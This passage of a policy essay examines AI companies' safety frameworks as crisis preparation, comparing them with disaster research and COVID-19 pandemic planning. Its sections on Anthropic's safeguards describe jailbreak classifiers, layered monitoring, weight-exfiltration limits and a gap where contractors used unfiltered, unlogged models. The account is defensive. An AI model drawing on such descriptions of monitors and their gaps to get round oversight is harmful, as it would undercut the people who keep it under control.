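The if-then commitments in a safety framework resemble these plans mainly in their wording. Suppose a company promises to have strong safeguards if a model could coach a novice through building a weapon. As Anthropic found, there is no recognisable moment when that condition is met. The promise also doesn't assign an action to any particular person. An on-call engineer's own rule would be much closer to what the psychologists studied: "If the monitor flags the same account twice in an hour, I will cut off its access and phone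 the head of security."

Even a plan as clear as that may help a company less than it helps a person. In most of the experiments, the person who made the plan also noticed the cue and carried out the action. In a company, an analyst may have to notice the attack, a manager pass on the warning, an executive approve a shutdown and an engineer carry it out. Suppose each has an 80 percent chance of doing their part promptly, independently of the others. All four steps then happen promptly 41 percent of the time. If a plan raises everyone's chance to 90 percent, that increases to 66 percent, but if only the analyst has learned the plan, it increases to just 46 percent.

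Motivation is another difference, because a shutdown that the security team badly wants may ruin the sales team's results for the quarter. Staff turnover also matters, because someone who joins after the planning has finished receives the written plan but has not formed any intention.

Some evidence from groups comes from an experiment with 28 teams of three students, described by Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer in *How can we master the 2020 Coronavirus pandemic?* Each member had different information, and the team could find the best option only by pooling it. Every team resolved to go back over the advantages of the options it was about to reject. Some teams also planned when to do this, which was when they picked up the sheet to record their decision. Those teams solved 12 percent of the cases and the others solved none. *Management in times of crisis* (2020), by the same researchers,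 reports preliminary evidence that a simple team plan of this kind helped about as much as giving the team a leader.

The result suggests that if-then plans can work for groups, not just individuals. But the teams with plans still got 88 percent of their decisions wrong, and a team of three students with six minutes to talk is very different from several departments with conflicting duties.

### Working together and finding the gaps

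People who plan together learn what their colleagues expect to do. Quarantelli says American communities often have three groups of disaster planners with little contact between them, one centred on the police, one on hospitals and one on the nuclear and chemical industries. Each group can have a sensible plan and still get in the others' way. He therefore counts education as a key part of planning, and says an organisation should teach others its own role and learn theirs.

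Writing a plan can teach people how to respond to a crisis, but only if the people who will respond take part. A policy team that writes a framework by itself, or adapts a rival's, may produce a good document without the engineers learning anything. A company also loses what its staff learned as people change jobs. Without regular revision, good planning "may become a paper shell without substance", as Quarantelli put it.

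Planning together also reveals problems while they are easy to fix. For example, a security team might plan to close an attacker's account the moment it detects an attack, while the lawyers plan to give the police a record of everything the attacker asked. In a meeting, an engineer could point out that closing an account deletes its history. Changing the software in a quiet week might take a day. If the company first learns of the problem during a real attack, it will already have deleted the evidence.

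This helps only if the planners go into enough detail to find the contradiction and someone has the time and authority to resolve it. Organisations can also learn from gaps that a real event exposes, but Quarantelli complains that they too often use their after-action reports to defend what they did.

He warns against trying to spell out every possibility, because specifics go out of date quickly and most people ignore a complicated plan. The staff can still work through the details together and keep the document short. They will remember much of what they learned about the account software even if the plan contains only a sentence about preserving evidence.

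### Why disaster researchers value planning more than plans

Quarantelli's first criterion for good planning is that it should focus on the process rather than on producing a document. Writing plans is only one of the eleven planning activities he lists, which also include meetings, drills, mutual aid agreements and informal contacts between groups. He thinks bureaucracies find this hard to accept because people often judge them by how many documents they produce. AI companies face similar pressure when outsiders score their frameworks, because a document is much easier to grade than a working relationship.

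In *Community emergency planning*, Dynes (1994) criticised planners for borrowing their assumptions from the military. These planners expect a disaster to cause chaos, and they try to impose control from above. Dynes proposed planning on the basis of continuity, coordination and cooperation. He also warned that new laws and technology, though meant as improvements, often make emergency planning more rigid. California's law on safety frameworks carries this risk. It may get a reluctant company to start planning, but it may also encourage the company to write only what it is sure it can comply with.

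These researchers also question whether a faster response is always better. Quarantelli says that finding out what is happening matters much more than acting immediately. Firefighters normally hurry to a burning building, but if they rush to a fire involving unknown chemicals, they can turn a small accident into a disaster. An AI company could make a similar mistake by publicly announcing a weakness before checking whether other developers' models share it. Preparation is useful partly because it helps people know which decisions can wait.

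Quarantelli calls his planning criteria necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and treats managing a disaster as a separate skill with its own criteria. He compares planning to military strategy and managing to tactics, most of which planners can't choose in advance. He supports the planning criteria with examples and references to field studies, mostly from developed countries, but doesn't estimate how much better a community does if it meets the criteria. His work therefore gives good reasons to prefer one kind of planning to another, but is weaker evidence about how much planning helps.

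### New York without its operations centre

On 11 September 2001, New York lost the emergency operations centre from which it had planned to manage a crisis. The $13 million centre was on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center, and as many as 68 city agencies were supposed to work together there. Staff had to evacuate it after the attack, and the building collapsed late that afternoon.

According to *Strength of a City*, published by the Social Science Research Council, the management and conduct of the emergency response continued without interruption through the most intense phase of the crisis, despite serious communications problems and an attack worse than anything in the agencies' worst-case plans.

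People who think improvisation matters more than planning often cite this case, and the city did manage without the centre, the most expensive part of its preparations. The loss also shows the danger of concentrating those preparations in one place, here a complex that terrorists had already bombed in 1993. An AI company would have the same weakness if the only people who could shut down a model had to communicate through a network that an attacker had taken over.

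In *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, Kendra and Wachtendorf call planning and preparedness the backbone of disaster response. They write that creativity helps people adapt to what they find, but they don't treat it as a substitute for planning. They also describe creativity as a process that organisations go through as well as a talent that some people have. On this view, officials who have lost their building can improvise better if they already know which agencies they need and what each can do.

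The response plausibly continued after the centre was lost because the agencies had planned together, but it may instead have continued because New York's agencies were large and experienced enough to cope anyway. Quarantelli's research lends some support to the second explanation, since he says most organisations perform about as well in a disaster as they do every day. A young AI company has had much less practice with emergencies than the New York Fire Department, so it can rely less on everyday competence. It may therefore gain more from planning, though it also has less experience to plan from.

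### How a plan can do harm

Quarantelli says that communities sometimes believe they are prepared merely because they have a written plan, and then neglect more important work. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls a plan that reassures people but that nobody could carry out a fantasy document. An emergency planner at New York City's health department, quoted in Government Technology, is even more critical, saying that having plans has "no correlation to improvement in disaster response" and that bad plans make the response slower and more hierarchical. This is one practitioner's opinion, and it is about having plans, so the process of planning could still help even if the opinion is right.

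A plan can also focus people's attention on the wrong threat. Bieleke and colleagues describe an experiment in which 102 students had to find the actor Bill Murray's year of birth while visiting a series of websites. Some had planned to look it up when they reached the Internet Movie Database, and they did better than the others if they came across that site. But if they could find the answer only on Wikipedia, they did worse than students with the same goal but no plan.

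In another experiment, people sorted shapes on a screen by pressing keys. An if-then plan for one shape cut their average response time to it from 721 to 624 milliseconds. It also lowered their accuracy from 94.3 to 90.5 percent on similar-looking shapes that needed a different key. These are small effects in artificial tasks, but a company could plausibly make the same kind of mistake. A team that has practised blocking jailbreaks might respond to strange outputs on the internet by tightening its filters, when someone has actually stolen the model and is running it without filters.

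Making more plans may not solve the problem. Bieleke and colleagues cite studies suggesting that if-then plans can become less effective when people make several of them or add a backup. They suggest making plans general enough to cover many situations. Quarantelli gives similar advice, based on his finding that much of the response to a disaster is the same whatever the cause. He cites Perry's list of six functions that nearly every disaster requires: warnings, evacuation, shelter, medical care, search and rescue, and protection of property. An AI company's list might include restricting access to a model, preserving records and reaching the people who can make decisions.

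The table keeps the nine-month safeguard and two-month warning from the lead-time example and adds two invented cases. In one, the company prepares something more general, which gives a shorter head start but is much more likely to fit the crisis. In the other, it prepares the specific safeguard and, if that is the wrong one, wastes a month trying to make it work.

| Preparation | Chance it fits | Gap if it fits | Gap if it doesn't | Expected gap |
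|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7 months | 7 months |
| Specific, five-month head start | 40% | 2 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| General, three-month head start | 90% | 4 months | 7 months | 4.3 months |
| Specific, with a month wasted if wrong | 40% | 2 months | 8 months | 5.6 months |

With these numbers, the general preparation is best on average, even though its head start is two months shorter. The specific safeguard is still better on average than no preparation if a wrong guess wastes one month, but it would be worse if a wrong guess wasted more than about three and a third months.

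General preparation can't replace all specialised work. Quarantelli accepts that some hazards need special provisions, such as a way to decontaminate an area after a radiation release. Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves probably needs them too, because a company that can quickly assemble its decision-makers will still lose the weights if nobody has built the defences.

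## What have the frameworks led companies to build and practise?

Anthropic's framework has led it to build defences that it would probably have built later, or less thoroughly, without it. There is much less evidence that the frameworks have led companies to practise for an emergency. Anthropic and OpenAI promised exercises in earlier versions of their frameworks, but public accounts of any are hard to find, and Anthropic has since dropped the promise.

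### The promises to rehearse

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic promised to develop internal procedures for several kinds of incident. These included a pause in training because a model had reached a capability threshold, a security breach involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak of a released model. The company also wrote, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios."

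The same version set out what Anthropic would do if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards that were not ready yet. Staff could block some of the model's answers, switch to a weaker model for a dangerous subject, or make the automated monitoring more sensitive. If these measures did not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from users, and if it could not secure the weights, it would delete them. A list like this is useful in an emergency because people can choose from it instead of thinking up options under pressure.

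Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has neither the list nor the promise of exercises. Anthropic calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" in the change log, but doesn't mention the removal there or in its announcement. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, lists eight governance measures, but exercises are not among them.

Anthropic may have moved the promise to another document. Version 3.0 of its framework says that Anthropic covers some legal requirements in separate documents, including the plan it published in December 2025 to comply with California's law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the plan covers how the company would respond to a safety incident, but a company can describe a response without rehearsing it.

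In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) put its Preparedness team in charge of safety drills and asked its internal advisory group to maintain a fast-track process for emergencies. OpenAI wanted regular drills to "stress-test against the pressures of our business and our own culture" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). Such drills could make an engineer less hesitant to take a profitable model offline. OpenAI has since rewritten its framework, most recently in 2026.

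Google DeepMind's original framework called for the company to write "response plans" when tests showed that a model was nearing a capability threshold. Such a plan is mainly about handling a risky model and needn't cover what staff do once something has gone wrong.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) includes a question asking companies whether they had run a full live emergency drill in the past twelve months, whether they had tested their ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within twelve hours, and whether they had a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. In its written comment on the question, Anthropic refers readers to its policy and its transparency page, and gives no details of a drill.

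A drill may still have taken place. Companies have reason not to discuss exercises, since an account of what went wrong could help an attacker. But Anthropic could publish the date of an exercise and the number of people who took part without revealing much. It has published much smaller details about its evaluations. When it reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short, all concerning tests of what its models could do, including a round of tests that it finished three days late.

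### How Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's work on its ASL-3 safeguards is the best documented case of a framework changing what a company did. The safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic published a non-binding plan for them in October 2024, seven months before switching them on.

The plan had several layers. Suppose a user asks for help making a pathogen more dangerous. A classifier, an AI model trained to recognise such requests, checks the question. Another checks the answer while the main model is still writing it, so the system can cut it off partway through. If the user finds a wording that gets past both, a slower monitoring system may still detect the exchange. In one version, a model that needs little computing power scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a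 more capable one.

Once staff learn of a new jailbreak, they retrain the classifiers to recognise it. If retraining takes too long, they can change the model's standing instructions in the meantime, and they pass difficult cases to human reviewers. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that it could find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to stop them adding much to an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. This work is full preparation for a crisis because it covers detection, decision and action. Staff presumably also get regular practice, since people keep finding new jailbreaks.

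Karnofsky, who advised on the policy at the time, says it was largely why researchers gave priority to the classifiers. Much of the remaining work was getting departments to act together. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep both up to date. Somebody had to decide which customers to exempt. Companies that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, met regularly with people from many departments to coordinate this work.

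These people would have to work together again in an emergency, and they would already have a good idea of who does what. Karnofsky thinks some of the "muscles" Anthropic built will be useful against other kinds of misuse, but he is quite unsure whether protecting against this kind was worth the effort.

The safeguards also had a large gap, which Anthropic disclosed in a 2026 risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 contractors used models without the filters, generating about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find suspicious conversations without searching the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even fairly unsophisticated attackers.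 Anthropic thinks that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of them.

An elaborate monitoring system does little to stop misuse by people whose conversations it doesn't cover. The case suggests that Anthropic prepared much better for attacks by ordinary customers than for attacks by people it had given inside access. It also shows a benefit of the newer framework, because Anthropic made the failure public in one of the risk reports the framework requires.

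### Security, and a report that changed decisions

The results on information security were mixed. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security standard to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Karnofsky says the policy led the company to build up its security capacity more aggressively, which he considers good. Much of the effort went into limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. Model weights are very large files, so such a limit gives defenders time to notice a theft. For example, if the weights took up one terabyte and a thief could send out only one megabyte per second without setting off an alarm, copying them would take more than eleven days.

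Anthropic staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, while others thought the company was aiming lower. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated the safeguards, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered, where previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It argued that jailbreaks were a likelier route to a weapon than stolen weights, at least at this level of model ability.

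Karnofsky thinks the stricter aim was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably meets the looser one even without its limits on outgoing data. He still considers the limits a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. A framework can lead a company to work hard on the defences named in it, which may not be the ones the company needs most.

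Before activating ASL-3, Anthropic wanted to explain to its board and the public why it believed its safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the resulting report, found that collecting the information in one place gave the company a much better understanding of its biggest weaknesses. The report also affected later decisions, because when someone proposes weakening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often point out that they will have to explain the change in the next update.

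This is the best evidence so far that a company can learn from planning, although it comes from one of the people who did the planning. Anthropic evidently agreed, because it made such reports a regular requirement. It published the first of the new Risk Reports, which is more than 100 pages long, in February 2026.

### Why work on the next level stalled

Anthropic had much more trouble preparing for ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, which people expected to include protection against state-backed thieves. According to Karnofsky, this effort lacked the urgency of the ASL-3 work. Staff could attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

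Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. ASL-3 was hard, but people could see how to finish it. Anthropic had based its goals for the higher levels on what would make the risk low, without considering whether it could meet them in time. If he is right, the old policy produced the least useful preparation for the most dangerous models.

### Would Anthropic have done this anyway?

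Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic and Karnofsky, who both have an interest in believing the policy accomplished something. Anthropic also had reasons besides the policy to build filters. Many of its employees worry about biological weapons, and a terrorist attack planned with its model would be disastrous for the company.

Some of Karnofsky's criticisms are better evidence than his praise that the policy changed what Anthropic did. He says staff put a lot of effort into protecting model weights because the policy called for it, and he now doubts that this was the best use of their time. A policy that only described what Anthropic already wanted to do would have been less likely to push people towards work that its own supporters question.

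Anthropic says that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons, and sees this as a sign of its influence. But those companies may have noticed the same danger as their models improved, in which case Anthropic would probably have built its own even without a policy.

It would help to compare companies that have frameworks with similar ones that don't, but there are few good candidates. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) mention in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that Alibaba and DeepSeek have neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published frameworks. Both have released the weights of many of their models, which anyone can run without the developer's filters, so they couldn't have relied on Anthropic's approach.

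xAI shows that a company can adopt a framework without letting it force much work. It included specific capability thresholds in a draft, released Grok 4 in July 2025, and then published a final version without those thresholds in August. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests were above the limits in the draft. xAI also released the model without the usual document describing its test results, although it had promised to share them.

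Anthropic's policy probably led the company to introduce the safeguards earlier and helped determine which threats they covered. If the company would have built the same filters nine months later without the policy, the policy would deserve credit for nine months of protection, which could be very valuable if an attacker appeared during that time, but not for everything the filters do afterwards.

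### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead used its Frontier Safety Roadmap to get this kind of work done. The roadmap is a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making sure that models don't cause harm of their own accord) and policy, most with deadlines. Anthropic (2026) gives the ASL-3 work as its example of how a public goal can get many departments to cooperate. The public version leaves out details that could help attackers, but all full-time employees can read the full version.

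Anthropic keeps an archive of goals it has finished, changed or abandoned. The table, based on Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), shows the outcomes of archived goals with deadlines up to January 2027.

| Goal | Original target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Study how keeping customer data longer could improve safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal |
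| Start experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Estimate the cost of working under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September; "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Prototype running on live systems |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
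| Check training and behaviour against the principles Anthropic publishes for its models | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants can | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its filters, and it wanted an internal method that did at least as well as all of them together. It built an automated system and tested it on eight questions against each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one to two days, while the outside contests took weeks or months.

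That speed could matter in a crisis, because the company could check within days whether a repair had worked. But the success is slightly narrower than the original goal, which covered chemical as well as biological weapons. Anthropic has not yet published the full account it promised.

The security projects show how planning can change people's minds. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, which have little or no connection to the outside world, would be feasible within the next year or two. It then built test environments to find out how much isolation would slow its work. By October, it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon.

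Under the goal it later retired, Anthropic promised to thoroughly test its methods for detecting misaligned models, but it admits that it did less testing than it intended. It also tried a new process for checking its training data, which found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so it stopped running the process routinely. That was sensible, and a strict rule might have forced staff to continue. But Anthropic retired the whole goal and, by October, had not set a new one for alignment.

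Mowshowitz complains in his review of version 3.0 that these are "public goals", not commitments. The record so far partly supports him, since Anthropic was free to postpone one deadline and retire a goal it had only partly met. But it reported each change with a date and a reason, and it postponed the security project to speed up more basic security improvements, which Karnofsky feared the old policy had crowded out.

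The data study also shows that a public goal isn't always necessary. Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal because it was already starting a major project on the subject and expected other internal processes to keep it moving.

Several goals remain open. By January 2027, Anthropic wants AI systems to investigate some suspected cyberattacks with little or no human help, and it wants central records of all its critical AI development work, which AI would search for signs of sabotage or theft. Both would help Anthropic detect a crisis, but none of the Roadmap's main goals is to rehearse how people would respond to one.

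### What a score for the text can show

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention and can score up to 100 percent. Discretionary wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm promise.

Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would get 51 percent, so the companies could improve a lot without inventing anything. The gap is largest for governance, where the best existing practices together would earn 75 percent and the median company gets 20. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third.

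Several results matter for responding to an incident. It is often unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer is zero. Seven of the twelve companies also score zero on internal audit, which could check whether an emergency procedure works. No company scores above 10 percent on looking for kinds of risk that it hasn't already listed. Companies also tend to promise future safeguards without specifying them.

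But as the researchers acknowledge, a company may have better procedures than it publishes, or may ignore the ones it does publish. A company also gets credit for describing a process even if the process is bad. For example, it can get a good mark for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. Anthropic got the highest mark for how it treats risks, but its policy did not reveal that thousands of contractors were using models with the filters and logs switched off.

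Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks may work better as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account. This is close to the argument that frameworks are valuable as preparation, but scoring their text can't show that it is true. The assessment covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise to run exercises. Anthropic has since removed that promise, which could lower its score in a new assessment even if its staff rehearse as often as before.

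## Did pandemic plans and exercises improve the response to COVID-19?

Before COVID-19, researchers had scored governments on their preparedness, and many of those governments had written and rehearsed plans for a pandemic. The scores did not predict well how countries coped. Exercises seem to have helped in South Korea, where participants used the results within weeks. They helped much less in Britain, where officials had not finished acting on most of the lessons.

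### What the preparedness scores measured

The best-known scores come from the Global Health Security Index, which rates 195 countries from 0 to 100. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, first published it in October 2019 with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. According to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*, researchers used public information to answer 140 questions about each country, which they grouped into 34 indicators and six categories. Four categories cover preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding to them and treating the sick. The fifth covers compliance with international norms, and the sixth, the risk environment, covers political and social conditions that make a country more vulnerable, such as an ineffective government.

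Just before the pandemic reached most of the world, the World Economic Forum's *These are the countries best prepared for health emergencies* (2020) reported on an index that ranked the United States first, with a score of 83.5, and Britain second, with 77.9. The average score was only slightly above 40, and the index's makers concluded that no country was fully prepared. Even the United States ranked only 19th for its risk environment. NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19* later acknowledged that the country had the highest score but not the best response.

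The researchers relied on public information, so it was easier for them to establish whether a country had a plan than whether its officials could carry it out. People who score AI companies' frameworks have the same difficulty, but COVID-19 let researchers compare countries' scores with what happened.

### Did countries with higher scores do better?

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a study in The Lancet, compared infection rates and the share of infected people who died across 177 countries between January 2020 and September 2021. The researchers adjusted for factors outside governments' control that might have affected the results, such as altitude and winter weather for infections, and age for deaths. They found no meaningful link between 12 measures of preparedness and the remaining differences in either rate. Burundi, the Philippines and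 the Dominican Republic scored low on preparedness but kept both rates low.

Trust was a better guide, with fewer infections in countries where more people trusted their government and, especially, each other. If trust caused the difference, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40 percent, and doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by about 13 percent. Bollyky and colleagues warn that their study wasn't designed to establish causes. People also tend to trust each other less in countries with more corruption and inequality, and those problems may have made the pandemic worse in other ways.

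A year later, a second team reached a more encouraging conclusion. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, compared 183 countries by their excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. COVID-19 was much more dangerous for old people, and rich countries tend to have both older populations and higher scores. To allow for this, they calculated

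ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US COVID-19 death rate in each age group × number of people in that group).

The ratio divides a country's excess deaths by the number of deaths it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate. If that number is 10,000 and the country had 15,000 excess deaths, its ratio is 1.5.

Adjusting for age changed the correlation between countries' scores and their excess deaths from a weak 0.11 to −0.39, so after the adjustment, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. Among countries with similar incomes, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a worldwide average ratio of 1.79.

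Under-reporting of deaths doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. Ledesma and colleagues emphasise that they corrected for it, but Bollyky and colleagues did too, using estimates from the same institute, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle. The correction matters because a country that tests widely and keeps good records will appear to have a worse epidemic than one that doesn't. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries did record infections and deaths more fully. The studies also used different editions of the index, but this doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either, since Ledesma and colleagues got nearly the same result with the older one.

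A more likely reason is that the studies measured different outcomes. If preparation reduced infections by 10 percent and deaths among the infected by another 10 percent, total deaths would fall by 19 percent, which is easier to detect than either effect alone. Bollyky and colleagues looked for the two effects separately, while Ledesma and colleagues looked at the total. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for many more differences between countries, including obesity and smoking. This could have removed a false link that remained in the other study, or hidden part of a real one.

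The encouraging result also depends on whose estimates of excess deaths are used, which is a bigger problem. The link disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues switched from the Seattle institute's estimates to those of the World Health Organization or The Economist. In countries with low scores, the Seattle institute's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Few of these countries register deaths reliably, so all three groups rely on statistical models. If the higher estimates are right, badly prepared countries did much worse than their records show. Some evidence supports this, including a study in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the country had reported. Three of the researchers work for NTI, which helps produce the index.

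*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this uncertainty by studying only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. It compared deaths with each country's own trend before the pandemic. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but when the study looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was not statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies scored about ten points higher on average, and they were also richer and better governed. Splitting the countries into smaller groups makes a real effect harder to detect, but the result suggests that the scores mostly reflected these wider advantages.

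| Study | Countries | Outcome | Did higher scores go with better outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 | Infections per person and deaths per infection | No |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Excess deaths, adjusted for age | Yes with one set of estimates, no with two others |
| Jang and colleagues | 59 | Deaths above each country's earlier trend | Yes in 2020 and 2021, but mostly not among countries at a similar stage of development |

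Geography may also hide the effect of preparation. A study summarised by PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, found that the index did predict health outcomes in places that aren't islands. An island can close its borders more easily, so it may do well even if it has prepared badly.

The index also measures planning and exercises separately. Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures, so they set a strict p-value cut-off of 0.0009 to avoid being misled by chance. After they allowed for income, the p-values were 0.0015 for the overall score, 0.035 for emergency planning and 0.08 for exercising plans, so none of the three met the cut-off. They still describe the overall score and emergency planning as linked to fewer deaths, but not exercises. Seven measures met the cut-off, and six of those concerned the risk environment, including effective government and inequality.

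These results don't show that exercises are useless, because a measure based on public information can't easily distinguish a government that learned from an exercise from one that filed the report and didn't act on it. Telling them apart requires looking at what particular governments rehearsed and what they did next.

When a government prepares for years and still responds badly, the plan may have been wrong for the crisis, officials may not have acted on what they learned from exercises, or leaders may not have used a plan that would have helped. The remedy depends on which of these happened. Better forecasting might improve a plan, but it won't help if nobody carries out the recommendations from exercises.

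### Britain: Alice and Cygnus

British health officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak four years before COVID-19. The most thorough account is Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which she chairs. Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, was a tabletop exercise about MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease that had broken out in South Korea the year before. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts.

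Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people, and whether Britain could isolate people in hotels. They agreed on 12 actions, including developing a test that laboratories could use on a larger scale, writing a briefing paper on South Korea's response, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The Department of Health was supposed to assign these actions to people, but never did. Its most senior civil servant told the inquiry that staff had partly carried out some of them. Staff did not complete the South Korean briefing or the quarantine plan. In September 2020, the department admitted that if it had understood the Asian response sooner, it might have started building testing systems earlier.

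Exercise Cygnus, held that October, was much larger. More than 950 people took part over three days, including ministers, officials from 13 government departments and staff from six prisons. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) describes it as a command post exercise, in which people mostly worked from their usual places and communicated by phone and email. This made it closer to an operational exercise than a tabletop one. It was set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. In the scenario, the government had ordered a vaccine, but it wasn't available yet.

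The exercise was good at finding problems. It showed that the basic command structure was sound, but that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed. Some organisations had no written plan and relied on staff's memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, though many of those staff were leaving. The health service planned to free up beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could cope.

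Preparing for Cygnus was also useful. Local resilience forums bring together emergency services, councils and other local bodies, and most of those that took part revised and rehearsed their plans beforehand because the exercise gave them a deadline. But only 8 of England's 42 forums took part.

In March 2017, the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to deal with the findings. It was supposed to finish in early 2018 but ran about two years late. The board didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019, partly because the government had moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, though Hallett points out that the board was already going to miss its deadline. Officials had finished a draft emergency bill and some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths, but in June 2020 work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus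 was still incomplete.

Ministers also took comfort from the board's existence. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry he had been reassured that there was "a resourced structure" to do the work. Quarantelli had warned against this kind of false reassurance.

### Was it the wrong plan?

Hallett concludes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, dealt with influenza, and the government virtually abandoned it as soon as COVID-19 arrived. Officials had separate arrangements for rarer and deadlier diseases, but designed them for small outbreaks. England's new treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases had eight beds in total. Public Health England expected to test a few hundred people in such an outbreak, and had no plan for mass testing or contact tracing.

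The exercises had the same gap, as none rehearsed mass testing, compulsory social distancing or lockdowns. Because Cygnus started in the seventh week of its fictional pandemic, participants never had to decide how to stop the virus before it spread widely. Nobody asked what Britain would do if a new disease like the one in Alice, the other 2016 exercise, spread as widely as the one in Cygnus.

However, a plan for influenza can be useful in a coronavirus pandemic. In both, hospitals need extra staff and protective equipment, and care homes need a way to cope with patients the hospitals send them. British officials had also had warnings about coronaviruses since a 2003 exercise on SARS, which raised issues with contact tracing, quarantine and protective equipment.

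The evidence therefore suggests that inaction explains more of Britain's poor preparation than the plan does, though the plan was a serious problem too. Carrying out every lesson from Cygnus wouldn't have given Britain a mass testing system, because the exercise didn't cover one. But after Alice, officials had the right recommendations, for tests that could be scaled up and a plan for quarantine, and didn't act on them. There is less reason to think leaders ignored a good plan, because the 2011 strategy contained little they could use against COVID-19.

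The inquiry has strong evidence about what officials did, because it can compel witnesses to testify and hand over documents, and it obtained more than 200 witness statements for this report. Its evidence about what would have happened if they had prepared differently is weaker. Hallett is confident that Britain would have been far better prepared if officials had acted on the lessons, but says only that "some" of the human and financial cost might have been avoided. The same ministers and an already overstretched health service would still have had to handle the pandemic.

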